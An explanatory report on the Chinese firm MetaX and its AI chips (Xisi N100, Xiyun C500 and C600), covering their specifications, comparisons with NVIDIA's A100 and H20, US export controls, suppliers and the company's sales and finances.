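# MetaX's AI chips: the Xisi N100, Xiyun C500 and Xiyun C600

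## MetaX's beginnings and the N100 inference chip, 2020 to 2023

MetaX (沐曦) is a Shanghai company that designs and sells graphics processors (GPUs), which data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Foreign suppliers, especially the American company NVIDIA, long dominated this market in China. Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian founded MetaX in September 2020, and its shares began trading on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in December 2025. Its three main data-centre chips are the Xisi N100, the Xiyun C500 and the Xiyun C600. Most public knowledge of them comes from MetaX itself, particularly the draft prospectus (*招股说明书*) it filed with the exchange on 30 June 2025, which includes accounts from 2022 to March 2025.

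The founders came from the GPU industry. According to *电子行业周报*, a weekly note from the brokerage Huaan Securities (Chen and Li, 2025), Chen Weiliang had led GPU design at one of the world's top GPU makers, including work on its MI line of general-purpose processors (MI is a brand of the American company AMD). Peng, the chief hardware architect, was the first ethnic Chinese woman to become an AMD Fellow, a senior engineering rank. Yang, who runs software architecture, was AMD's first Fellow in Greater China and later worked for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip arm.

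MetaX is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. A foundry produces the silicon wafers, packaging and testing firms turn the wafers into finished chips, and board makers mount the chips on cards that slot into a server. MetaX then sells the cards, and sometimes whole servers containing them. It avoids the cost of a factory this way but still has to pay its engineers. In 2022 it spent 648 million yuan on research and development and took in 0.43 million yuan in revenue. Investors covered the difference. *Chinese GPU startup MetaX raises $154 million in series A funding*, by 爱集微, describes a first large round of 1 billion yuan led by two state-owned funds. Gao (2022), in *Chip Maker METAX Bags CNY 1 Billion From Pre-B Funding Round*, reported another billion yuan in July 2022, before MetaX had sold anything.

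The prospectus divides the products into three lines. The N series (Xisi) is for inference, the C series (Xiyun) for training and inference, and the G series (Xicai), still in development, for graphics.

### What these chips do

GPUs were first designed to draw images, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of pixels at once. Neural networks involve similar work. Most of their running time is spent multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate many entries of the result at the same time. A GPGPU is a GPU that keeps this parallel machinery but omits the hardware used only for graphics. Its designers usually use the space saved to add instructions for matrix arithmetic. It is still programmable, so it can run new models as well as current ones. The alternative is an ASIC, a chip designed for one narrow task, which can be more efficient at that task but is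 of little use for others.

Training and inference make different demands on such a chip. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting every parameter a little. The hardware has to hold the parameters, the pending adjustments and many intermediate results. Hundreds or thousands of chips share the work of training a large model and constantly exchange data, so performance depends heavily on the links between them. Inference runs the finished model on new inputs. It needs less memory for each parameter and can use less precise numbers, and buyers mostly care about delay, electricity use and cost per answer.

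The format determines how coarse the numbers are. FP16 and BF16 store numbers with fractional parts in 16 bits; BF16 covers a wider range at lower precision, which helps in training. FP8 does the same in 8 bits. INT8 stores only whole numbers from −128 to 127, and engineers convert a trained model to it by rescaling and rounding its parameters. Halving the bits halves the memory a model takes up and often doubles the speed. NVIDIA, for instance, rates its H100 at 2,000 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) in FP16, 4,000 in FP8, and 4,000 TOPS (the whole-number equivalent) in INT8. Those ratings assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model and otherwise fall by half, so a speed figure is of little use without the format and conditions.

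Peak speed also means little if data cannot reach the processor fast enough. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, occupies 14 gigabytes in FP16. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all 14 gigabytes from memory. The H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, some 14 billion operations, would take about 14 microseconds at peak speed. With a single user, the chip therefore spends almost all its time waiting for memory. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can use one read of the parameters for all of them, but bandwidth remains a hard limit. This is why AI chips carry HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

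A table of TFLOPS also leaves out software. Programmers write for NVIDIA's chips through CUDA, its platform for general computing on GPUs, and a typical buyer already owns CUDA code, relies on libraries tuned for it and employs people who know it. A rival card that needs that code rewritten can cost more in engineering time than it saves on hardware. MetaX's software stack, MXMACA, has a programming interface that closely follows CUDA's, so that developers can move existing programs across with few changes. By MetaX's own count, MXMACA supports more than 6,000 CUDA applications, though they may not run as fast as on the hardware they were tuned for. Chen and Li list technical standards, users' habits and the long trials that big buyers insist on as reasons why Chinese GPUs were slow to win customers.

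### The N100

In January 2022, MetaX sent the design of its first chip, the N100, to be manufactured. It had working chips that September and began mass production in April 2023. Sending a design to be manufactured, called tape-out, is risky because the foundry has to make a costly set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit on silicon, and months pass before anyone can test the result. A serious design mistake means making new masks and waiting again.

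MetaX's June 2025 prospectus lists the N100 with 16 gigabytes of HBM2e, a type of high-bandwidth memory common in data-centre cards at the time, and XCORE 0.5, the first version of the company's own architecture. The chip also has dedicated circuits for decoding video in H.264, H.265, AV1 and the Chinese standard AVS2. The product entry doesn't give the chip's speed, power draw or process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, where a smaller number in nanometres generally means denser circuits).

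The only speed figures for the N100 come from launch coverage. In *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Emerges With Xisi N100, Gaming Card Coming Soon*, Shilov reported 160 TOPS in INT8 and 80 TFLOPS in FP16 on a low-profile, single-slot card. He compared it with NVIDIA's A30, an entry-level data-centre card that reaches 330 and 165, so on paper the N100 has just under half the A30's speed in either format. TechPowerUp printed the same numbers, but both outlets were following the Chinese news site IT Home, so their reports count as one source. The figures are peak ratings, probably MetaX's own, and Shilov cautioned that the software has to work and the chip has to be able to reach its peak.

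The N100's process node is less certain. Peddie's *MetaX Tech plans gaming GPU* calls the N series a 7 nm design, and Tom's Hardware's *China's Domestic 7nm Gaming GPU Should Arrive in 2025* also describes MetaX taping out a 7 nm GPU. Both articles draw on a press interview with Yang, which may be the source of the figure. When the card came out, Shilov wrote that MetaX would not disclose the process or the foundry. The prospectus's cost analysis puts the C-series boards on a more advanced process than the inference boards, so if the N100 is a 7 nm chip, the C series must use a process more advanced than 7 nm. It seems safest to treat 7 nm as an unconfirmed press figure.

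Shilov also doesn't report the N100's power draw. Low-profile, single-slot cards often draw all their power from the server slot, which supplies at most 75 watts. The N100 may well do the same, but that is a guess based on its shape.

Shilov reported MetaX's claim that the N100 could encode 128 video streams or decode 96, with support for resolutions up to 8K. MetaX did not state the resolution for those stream counts, which matters because an 8K frame has sixteen times as many pixels as a 1080p frame.

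Even so, the design makes sense for processing camera video. A traffic camera sends compressed video, which must be decoded into separate frames before a neural network can look for a number plate. If the server's main processor does the decoding, it can easily become the bottleneck. The N100 decodes the video on the card and can pass the frames straight to its computing units. Ninety-six streams at 25 frames a second come to 2,400 frames a second, which would leave about 67 billion INT8 operations for each frame at the advertised peak. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network from 2015, needs roughly 8 billion per image, so the chip could fall well short of its peak, as real chips do, and still keep up. The network's roughly 25 million parameters take up a tiny part of the 16 gigabytes, and each is used many times per image, which keeps the load on memory low. MetaX lists face recognition,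 image recognition and video conversion as typical uses, with customers in city management, traffic and education. TechPowerUp reported that the card appeared at a trade fair for public-safety products, which is consistent with these uses.

The N100 is much less suited to large language models, which have no use for a video decoder and need memory above all. The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would fill 14 of the N100's 16 gigabytes, leaving little for the text it is working on. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least five cards even in INT8, and the prospectus describes a fast link between cards for the C series but mentions none for the N100. Memory bandwidth is probably a problem as well. MetaX gives no figure for it in the product entry, but a single stack of HBM2e can hold 16 gigabytes and delivers at most around 460 gigabytes a second. If the N100 uses one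 such stack, the 7-billion-parameter model would generate no more than about 33 tokens a second for one user.

MetaX aimed its later inference products at this gap. The N260 has 64 gigabytes of HBM2e memory and is used in office-sized machines that run models such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The N300, still in development in June 2025, uses newer HBM3 memory and a Chinese supply chain.

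### Sales, and what MetaX gained

The N100 entered mass production five months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By the end of 2023, buyers were turning towards hardware for generative models, and MetaX attributes the drop in sales in 2024 to this shift. The revenue figures below are from the audited accounts in the prospectus and cover all of MetaX's inference boards.

| Period | Boards sold | Revenue (million yuan) | Average price (yuan) | Average cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
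|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52 | 0.43 | 8,200 | 6,200 | 24.1% |
| 2023 | 2,042 | 13.76 | 6,700 | 6,400 | 5.4% |
| 2024 | 512 | 3.49 | 6,800 | 6,100 | 10.1% |
| January to March 2025 | 1,350 | 4.01 | 3,000 | 2,800 | 6.4% |

The 52 boards sold in 2022 were a single order. The last two rows also include small sales of later N-series boards, which MetaX gives as the reason for the better margins. These must have been N260s, since the N300 was not yet finished, but MetaX does not say how many it sold. Because they sold for more than the N100, the average N100 price must have been less than 3,000 yuan in early 2025.

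The margin for that quarter also overstates how well the business was doing, because MetaX had written down its stock of N100 chips, boards and materials at the end of 2024. The write-down recognised that the stock was worth less than MetaX had paid for it, and it lowered the recorded cost of boards sold afterwards. At the 2024 cost of 6,100 yuan per board, a price of 3,000 yuan would have lost MetaX about half the cost of each board.

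MetaX also built many more boards than it sold. Chen and Li put sales at 21.67% of production in 2022, which means MetaX made about 240 boards and sold 52. In 2023 the ratio was 39%, including the first C-series boards. The analysts attribute the surplus to orders placed ahead of expected demand and to stockpiling against political risk.

By March 2025, the inference boards had brought in 21.7 million yuan in revenue and about 1.5 million in gross profit. In 2023 alone, MetaX spent nearly 700 million yuan on research and earned 22.2 million from licensing parts of its chip designs to other companies, more than the boards' total revenue. MetaX's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), its unaudited interim report for the first half of that year, still lists the N100 as a product.

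The N100 gave MetaX practice in bringing a chip to market. In its prospectus, MetaX says the chip established its whole process from design through manufacture to sales, and gave it suppliers and sales channels it could use again. The company had an incentive to describe a weak seller favourably to future shareholders, but a fabless start-up does have to learn how to get a design through a foundry, a packaging firm and a board maker, and learning on a smaller chip costs less. MetaX also reports that each of the three GPUs it developed between 2020 and 2025 needed only one tape-out, which gives the claim some support. The C500, which went into mass production in February 2024, uses XCORE 1.0, the next version of the N100's architecture.

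## The C500 and its comparison with NVIDIA's A100, 2023 to 2025

The Xiyun C500 was MetaX's first chip for training as well as inference. On 14 June 2023, MetaX announced that the first samples had passed their functional tests. *MXC500 测试完成，沐曦加速 AI 训练布局* (Fang, 2023), a brokerage note published the next day, described the C500 as a 7 nm GPGPU intended to compete with NVIDIA's A100 and A800. The A100 was released in 2020 and was used to train many of the large language models of the following years. NVIDIA made the A800, which calculates at the same speed but has slower links to other chips, so that it could keep selling in China after the US restricted the A100. Mass production of the C500 began in February 2024.

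MetaX lists the C500 with 64 gigabytes of HBM2e memory, four times as much as the N100, and the XCORE 1.0 architecture, which has more than 600 instructions. Its scalar units work on single numbers, its vector units on rows of numbers and its tensor units on blocks of a matrix. MetaX says its training chips support formats from FP64, used in scientific computing, down to FP4. That list probably covers more than one generation of chips, because according to the prospectus, FP8 tensor instructions were added in the C600. A C500 could still store a model in FP8 to save memory, but it would probably have to convert the numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them, so FP8 would not speed up the arithmetic.

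The C550 has the same architecture as the C500 and the same 64 gigabytes of memory. Its product entry differs only in listing a higher "compute density", without a figure. The product table omits the C588, another card in the family, and gives no TFLOPS figures for any card.

### Links and software

The standard PCIe connection in a server is too slow for chips that train a model together. MetaX's alternative, MetaXLink, connects the processors directly. Each C500 has seven MetaXLink ports, so every card in a group of eight can link directly to the other seven. MetaX says the technology can join up to 64 cards, with a choice of layouts.

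According to the prospectus, MetaXLink matches the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H200, which is 900 gigabytes a second. If so, the C500 has 50% more bandwidth than the A100, which has 600. MetaX gives no figure for MetaXLink itself, though it puts most Chinese competitors at 200 to 400. The advantage applies only within a group of chips linked by MetaXLink. Data leaving the group travels over a conventional network, where even a fast 400-gigabit connection carries only 50 gigabytes a second.

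Performance also depends on MetaX's software, MXMACA. It runs MetaX's own routine for each CUDA call, such as a request for a matrix multiplication, and the speed depends on how well that routine has been tuned for the chip. MetaX concedes that Chinese GPUs often perform well below their theoretical ratings because of software.

The best public evidence on this comes from *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which describes training two language models on hundreds of C550s. Most of the researchers work at Chinese research institutes, but two are MetaX employees. They redirected the CUDA calls to MetaX's software, then rewrote the slow steps they found using MetaX's libraries. For routines written in Triton, a GPU programming language less tied to one manufacturer, they searched for the settings that worked best on the C550.

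Pan and colleagues then timed a section of their model on a C550 and an A100. The total times were within 2% of each other, but the differences on individual steps were much larger. The feed-forward layers, which are mostly large matrix multiplications, ran about 6% faster on the C550. Linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual way a model relates words to each other, took 24 to 55% longer. They see better code for linear attention as the most direct way to close the remaining gap. The same card could therefore perform much worse for a buyer with an unusual model than for a buyer with a common one.

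### How close is the C500 to the A100?

Press reports often put the C500 at about 75% of the A100 and attribute the figure to MetaX. Others call the two chips comparable.

The claim that the C500 is comparable to the A100 seems to come from marketing. Fang's note, written eight months before mass production, gives the A100 as the chip's target. In June 2024 Reuters wrote that MetaX had marketed its chips as comparable to NVIDIA's, and the prospectus claims they have reached the level of mainstream high-end foreign processors. None of these statements comes with a measurement.

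The 75% figure most likely refers to peak speed in FP16 or BF16, the usual measure for training chips. The A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS, so 75% would be 234. In comparing itself with competitors, MetaX gives neither number, but it puts NVIDIA's main products at roughly 300 to 2,000 TFLOPS and those of most leading Chinese firms at 100 to 300, and places the C500 series in the "first tier" in China. A chip with 234 TFLOPS would fit that description.

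EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500*, a page in an online database of AI chips, gives a much lower figure. The table below compares both speeds and the C500's memory with those of the 80-gigabyte A100.

| Measure | C500 | A100 | Ratio | Origin of the C500 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 128 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 41% | EvoKernel |
| 16-bit speed | 234 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS | 75% | Worked back from the press claim |
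| Memory capacity | 64 GB | 80 GB | 80% | MetaX |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 2.04 TB/s | 88% | EvoKernel |

NVIDIA also sold an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and about 1.56 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The C500 has 60% more memory and about 16% more bandwidth than that version.

The bandwidth figure is believable, because four stacks of HBM2e, at 16 gigabytes and up to 460 gigabytes a second each, give 64 gigabytes and 1.84 terabytes a second. The 128 TFLOPS figure is much more doubtful. EvoKernel labels it a vendor claim but cites only MetaX's home page, and notes that some of its fields are estimates. Its one measured result for the C500 is 134% of the theoretical maximum, which is impossible, so either a specification is too low or the test or the calculation is wrong. The page also gives MetaXLink's limit as eight cards, while MetaX says it is 64.

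A speed test of the C550, a denser version of the C500, gives another check on the C500's peak speed. Pan and colleagues measured one C550 processing 11,847 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each token takes at least about 14 billion operations, so the chip sustained about 166 TFLOPS. The C500's peak could still be 128 TFLOPS, but the C550's peak would then have to be at least 30% higher with the same architecture, and probably far more, since real programs never reach the peak. The A100 sustained about 179 TFLOPS in the same test, or 57% of its rating.

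This evidence makes 75% of the A100's peak 16-bit speed a reasonable estimate for the C500, but MetaX's own specification has not yet confirmed it.

On real work in the same test, the C550 ran at 74% of the A100's speed with inputs of 1,024 tokens (the paper reports 77%, but its throughput figures give 74%). The ratio rose steadily with input length, reaching 93% at 16,384 tokens. Over that range, the A100's speed increased by 15% and the C550's by 43%, which suggests that the C550 loses more time to fixed overheads on small jobs.

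No single ratio describes how the C500 compares with the A100 in every use. When a chip generates text for one user, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the C500 should come close to 88% of the A100's speed if the software is good. Memory capacity determines how many whole chips a model needs. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes in FP16, which fits on two 80-gigabyte A100s but needs three C500s.

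### Training on large clusters

MetaX's main evidence that its GPUs can handle large-scale training is a run on about a thousand of them. The model had 128 billion parameters and used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. MetaX reports a scaling efficiency of around 95% and more than 14 days without a fault.

A scaling efficiency of 95% means a thousand chips did as much work as 950 would if working together caused no losses. MetaX doesn't say how many chips it used as the baseline, and a high figure is easier to reach from a baseline of a hundred chips than from one. Scaling efficiency also doesn't measure how well each chip was working. If a chip runs at 20% of its peak speed in a small group and 19% in a large one, the efficiency is still 95%.

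Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. A claim circulates that MetaX's clusters reach 60 to 80%, but the prospectus's description of the 128-billion-parameter run includes no MFU. The claim is hard to accept without details, since large training runs on NVIDIA chips usually reach between 30 and 50%. Mixture-of-experts models tend to do worse because the chips spend more time exchanging data. It's also easy to overstate such a model's MFU by counting all its parameters instead of only those each token uses.

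The published MFU is far lower. Pan and colleagues report 23.4% on the C550, against 25.8% on NVIDIA's A800. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, replaced its attention layers with ones that need less computation, and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens. This produced a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 76 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. For the longest inputs, the smaller model ran on 256 chips in 32 groups of eight. Each group worked on different data, and the eight chips in a group split each input between them.

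Utilisation was little better on the A800, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the unusual model and its immature code. *SpikingBrain* gives training figures that imply a peak of about 280 TFLOPS for the C550, or 90% of the A800's 312. At the reported MFU, each C550 did around 66 TFLOPS of useful work and each A800 did 80, so the C550 trained at roughly four-fifths of the A800's speed. The C550's implied peak also fits a figure of about 234 TFLOPS for its predecessor, the C500, as it would be some 20% higher.

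The paper's most striking result, a speed-up of more than 100 times on inputs of 4 million tokens, comes from tests on NVIDIA H100s and is not evidence of how MetaX's chips perform.

The claim of reliability looks better supported. Training on the C550s ran for over two weeks without interruption, similar to MetaX's own claim for a smaller number of chips. MetaX's run ended after 14 days because the job was finished, so the chips could run without interruption for at least that long. A thousand chips running for 14 days is equivalent to one chip running for about 38 years. But one good run can't establish a typical failure rate, and "without a fault" might not rule out small failures that the software repaired. Pan and colleagues describe one such safeguard, in which the system copies its state to the servers' main memory before writing it to disk. This cuts saving time by 85% and speeds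 up recovery after a failure.

### Who made the C500?

MetaX's prospectus doesn't name the foundry, but the evidence points to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. In June 2024 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that MetaX had submitted a less powerful design, which the sources called the C280, to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with US rules. The sources also said that MetaX had run out of C500s in China earlier in 2024. MetaX did not respond to Reuters, and TSMC declined to comment on individual customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024). The prospectus also lists CoWoS-S among MetaX's packaging skills. This is weaker evidence, because although CoWoS-S is TSMC's brand name for a way of mounting processors and HBM side by side, engineers sometimes use the name loosely.

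The prospectus identifies the largest suppliers of wafers and memory only by letter. The table shows MetaX's purchases from them in millions of yuan. A dash means the supplier was not among the top five in that period.

| Supplier | Goods | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | HBM | 8.0 | 63.6 | 326.8 | 92.1 |
| Company B | Outsourced processing | – | – | 59.2 | 17.6 |
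| Company C | Wafers and processing | – | – | – | 15.3 |
| Company D | Wafers and processing | – | 56.7 | 398.0 | – |
| Company E | Wafers and processing | 7.6 | 36.5 | – | – |

Company D became a supplier when the C500 appeared and provided nearly all the wafers in the year MetaX began mass production, so it probably made the chip. If so, Company D is most likely TSMC or a firm that orders from TSMC on MetaX's behalf. Company E was already selling wafers in 2022, when the N100 was MetaX's only product, and may have made that chip. Two different foundries would also help explain the conflicting reports about process nodes. If Fang is right that the C500 is a 7 nm chip, the N100's less advanced process is probably older than 7 nm.

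### US export controls

TSMC has to follow US rules on chips for China because it uses American chipmaking equipment, as China Economic Review's *Chinese chip firms downgrading designs to retain TSMC production* explains. The rules of October 2022 required a licence for chips that reached both a link bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The A100 has a link bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so it needed a licence. At 234 TFLOPS, the C500 would score 3,744, and a C550 at 280 TFLOPS would score 4,480, so both could have very fast links and still stay within the rules.

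In October 2023 the US dropped the bandwidth test and added limits on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 now needed a licence if its density was 1.6 or more. A C500 scoring 3,744 would have to be larger than 2,340 square millimetres to stay below that density, but chipmaking machines can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. On these figures the new rules restricted the C500, which would explain why MetaX went back to TSMC with a weaker chip.

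It's less clear how MetaX obtained so many wafers from Company D in 2024. That year it made 32,563 training-and-inference boards, more than twice as many as it sold, so any shortage of C500s early in the year cannot have lasted. The foundry may have delivered wafers from earlier orders or had a licence. Some of the boards could also contain the weaker C280, although the prospectus's product table doesn't list it.

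In the first quarter of 2025 MetaX bought 14.8 million yuan of wafers, about 85% less than in an average quarter of 2024, and Company D was no longer among its top five suppliers. *Further Chip Restrictions on China* describes how TSMC, on US orders, told Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced designs. In January 2025 the US also tightened the checks that foundries must make on their customers. MetaX had large stocks by then and may have needed fewer wafers, but a foundry cut-off seems the more likely reason for such a sharp fall.

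Export controls were extended to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, in a package that also targeted about 140 companies, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #restrictions*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that the ban covers HBM sold on its own, while a finished chip containing HBM can still go to China if it stays within the speed limits. This distinction matters a great deal for a company like MetaX, which buys the memory separately and has it packaged with its processors.

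MetaX describes Company A as a well-known supplier of HBM. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made HBM in large volumes at the time, and SemiAnalysis names Samsung as China's biggest source, so the best guess is that Company A is Samsung or one of its distributors. MetaX still bought 92.1 million yuan of memory from Company A in early 2025, after the ban. Some of it may have left the factory before the ban, but the purchase figures don't show when MetaX ordered it or how it arrived.

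Each C500 needs HBM and a processor from an advanced foundry, so losing either source would eventually stop production. MetaX had prepared for this by designing the C600 for a Chinese supply chain, and in October 2024 it sent the chip to be manufactured. Company C, the new wafer supplier in early 2025, may be the C600's foundry, but the only evidence is the timing.

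## The C600, the H20 comparison and sales since listing, 2024 to 2026

The C600 took 19 months to get from tape-out to mass production, four months longer than the N100. MetaX sent the design to the foundry in October 2024. Citing MetaX's answers to the stock exchange, the brokerage analyst 李 (2025) reported in *沐曦股份（688802.SH）* that the first chips came back in July 2025 and worked when powered on. MetaX dates the public launch to 24 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It planned trial production for the end of 2025. At that stage a foundry makes limited batches before testing is complete, and the designer bears the cost of any fault. Mass production began in May 2026.

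Some press accounts give the wrong dates for the C600. Red Hot Cyber's *Made in China! Muxi presents the Xiyun C600 general-purpose GPU* (2025) puts the launch in October 2025, which is three months late. It also expects mass production by the end of that year, probably confusing it with trial production. TrendForce's *China's GPU IPO Wave Intensifies* correctly put mass production in the first half of 2026.

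Red Hot Cyber also reports that the project started in February 2024. If so, MetaX had eight months before tape-out, which is very short for a new data-centre GPU and would suggest that the C600 reuses much of the C500's design. Its architecture's name, XCORE 1.5, also suggests this.

By June 2026 MetaX had spent 589 million of the 1.37 billion yuan planned for the C600 project. In the first half of that year it spent 164 million yuan on the C600 and 179 million on improving the older C-series chips, so the C500 family still took up a lot of its engineers' time.

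### Specifications and FP8

The C600 uses a new generation of MetaXLink and HBM3e, a faster type of high-bandwidth memory than the C500's HBM2e. MetaX's interim report describes the chip as considerably faster than the C500 but omits most of the figures a buyer would want.

| Feature | C500 | C600 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | XCORE 1.0 | XCORE 1.5 |
| Memory | 64 GB of HBM2e | HBM3e, capacity not stated |
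| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s (EvoKernel) | Not stated |
| 16-bit speed | About 234 TFLOPS (estimate) | Not stated |
| FP8 matrix arithmetic | No | Yes, speed not stated |
| Power | 350 W (EvoKernel) | Not stated |

MetaX now advertises that its GPUs in general can be linked in groups of 2 to 128 cards, up from a maximum of 64 in the prospectus. In the same report, MetaX also describes MetaXLink as scaling to "dozens" of cards, so 128 may be a design limit that few customers have tried. The Chinese news site 环球网 reports that the C600 has error-correcting memory and other features for detecting and containing faults, which matter to banks and government offices.

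The C600's clearest improvement over the C500 is FP8 arithmetic. An FP8 number has one bit for its sign and seven split between range and precision. One common version represents values up to 448, and another reaches 57,344 with less precision. Engineers multiply each block of numbers by a scaling factor to fit the available range, and add the results in a more precise format. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely this way and released the parameters in FP8.

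V3 has 671 billion parameters, so it occupies about 671 gigabytes in FP8 and twice that in 16 bits. With 64 gigabytes per card, it needs at least 11 cards in FP8 and at least 21 in 16 bits. The C500 can save memory by storing the model in FP8, but only the C600 also gains speed from FP8. The speedup is largest in training and in processing long prompts, where arithmetic is the main limit.

XCORE 1.5 also has an instruction for transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns). Training uses transposes constantly, because calculating how to adjust a layer's parameters involves multiplying by the transposes of matrices used in the forward pass. Transposing in hardware reduces the time spent rearranging data.

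### How Chinese is the C600?

MetaX calls the C600 its first chip made with a "fully domestic process" (全国产工艺) and considers this the chip's most important feature. 环球网 lists design, manufacture, packaging and testing as the steps done in China, but does not list memory.

HBM3e is the hardest part to reconcile with a broad reading of the claim. On 30 October 2026, CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, was still two months away from its planned mass production of HBM3e, according to *長鑫存儲季度利潤540億 上市後首份業績亮眼* (陳, 2026). The C600 had been in mass production since May. Unless MetaX used early samples from a Chinese supplier or changed the type of memory, the HBM3e probably came from abroad. MetaX could have bought it before the US restricted such sales in December 2024, or obtained it indirectly later.

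MetaX's own statements about its suppliers are more modest than the slogan. The company said that by June 2026 it had made "some breakthroughs" in finding Chinese sources for wafers, packaging, memory, design software and licensed circuit designs. It also warned investors that some suppliers would be hard to replace quickly at the same quality. The claim is therefore believable for the processor and its packaging, but doubtful for the finished product, which includes memory.

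MetaX has named neither the foundry nor the process node. 李 describes the process only as advanced and Chinese. The most likely foundry is SMIC, China's largest, which already makes 7 nm-class processors for Huawei in volume. If the C600 is also a 7 nm-class chip, its process is no denser than the one reported for the C500, and most of the improvement must come from the design, the memory and FP8. MetaX nearly acknowledges this when it writes that good circuit design can make up for performance lost to an older process. It also lists combining several smaller chips in one package among its skills, and could have done so here, but it doesn't say whether the C600 uses this technique.

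In May 2026 the C600 passed China's national assessment of security and reliability (安全可靠测评). Two state bodies run the assessment jointly, one responsible for information security and the other for state secrets. They consider a product's core technology, its security and whether its maker can keep supplying it, but they don't rank chips by speed. Passing gives some outside support to the claim that the C600 is made in China, although the assessors don't publish their evidence.

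The result matters most for sales to the state. Procurement standards from the end of 2023 require Chinese government bodies to ask for processors and operating systems that have passed the assessment when they buy computers and servers. It's less clear how strictly this applies to AI cards. A pass at least removes an objection a cautious official could raise, and imported chips have little chance of passing.

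### The comparison with NVIDIA's H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Its 16-bit speed is 148 TFLOPS, less than half that of the A100. Multiplying that speed by 16 bits gives a score of 2,368. For scores between 1,600 and 2,400, the limit on performance density is 3.2, and the H20's density is about 2.9. At 2,400 the limit tightens to 1.6. Those rules did not cap memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the H20 96 gigabytes of HBM3 with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes a second, twice that of the A100.

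Nobody appears to have published a test of a MetaX chip against the H20. MetaX claims only that its products match high-end foreign processors "of the same type", without naming one. 环球网 reported that some customers found the C500 as good as comparable foreign chips or better, but did not identify the customers, the chips or the task. Whether the C500 matches the H20 depends on the measure. At an estimated 234 TFLOPS, the C500 has almost 60% more 16-bit speed than the H20, but it has two-thirds of the memory and 45% of the bandwidth. In FP8 the H20 reaches 296 TFLOPS, which is more than the C500's full 16-bit speed.

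Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, a chip that reads the whole model once per token can generate at most 64 tokens a second, compared with 143 at 4 terabytes a second. Storing the model in 8 bits doubles both limits, so the ratio between the chips stays the same.

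| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second, 16-bit model | Most tokens per second, 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C500 | 1.8 TB/s | 64 | 129 |
| H20 | 4.0 TB/s | 143 | 286 |
| C600, if it has four full-speed HBM3e stacks | 4.8 TB/s | 171 | 343 |

The C600 row is a guess at the chip's maximum memory bandwidth. A stack of HBM3e delivers up to about 1.2 terabytes a second, and EvoKernel shows the C500 with four stacks of an older type of memory. The C600 would exceed the H20's bandwidth if it also has four stacks and runs them near full speed, but not if it has only three.

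Computing speed matters again when a chip serves many users at once. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the H20 peaks at about 5,300 tokens a second, which it reaches with 37 simultaneous users. The C500 could reach 8,400, and would pass the H20 at around 82 users if their conversations took up no memory. But the chip has to store each conversation and reread it for every new token. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, each token of text takes up about 0.2 megabytes. The C500 has 36 gigabytes left after loading the model, so it would pass the H20 only if the conversations averaged less than about 1,000 tokens. Many chatbot sessions are longer than that, and coding tools routinely work with tens of thousands of tokens.

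The C500 should process a prompt faster than the H20, because the chip handles many prompt tokens together. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 280 trillion operations, which would take the C500 1.2 seconds at peak speed and the H20 1.9 seconds. Training favours the C500 for the same reason. Both advantages depend on the estimate of 234 TFLOPS. If EvoKernel's doubtful figure of 128 TFLOPS were correct, the C500 would be slower than the H20 at arithmetic as well.

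### Sales since the listing

MetaX raised 3.9 billion yuan after costs when it listed in December 2025 under the stock name 沐曦股份. According to the summary of its audited 2025 annual report, revenue rose 121% to 1.64 billion yuan, and its loss fell to 789 million yuan, a little over half the 2024 loss. In the table below, amounts are in millions of yuan and the 2026 figures are unaudited.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items | Cash flow from operations |
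|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,644 | −789 | −830 | −1,260 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,324 | 612 | −49 | −1,297 |
| July to September 2026 | 1,500 | 27 | 308 | −41 |

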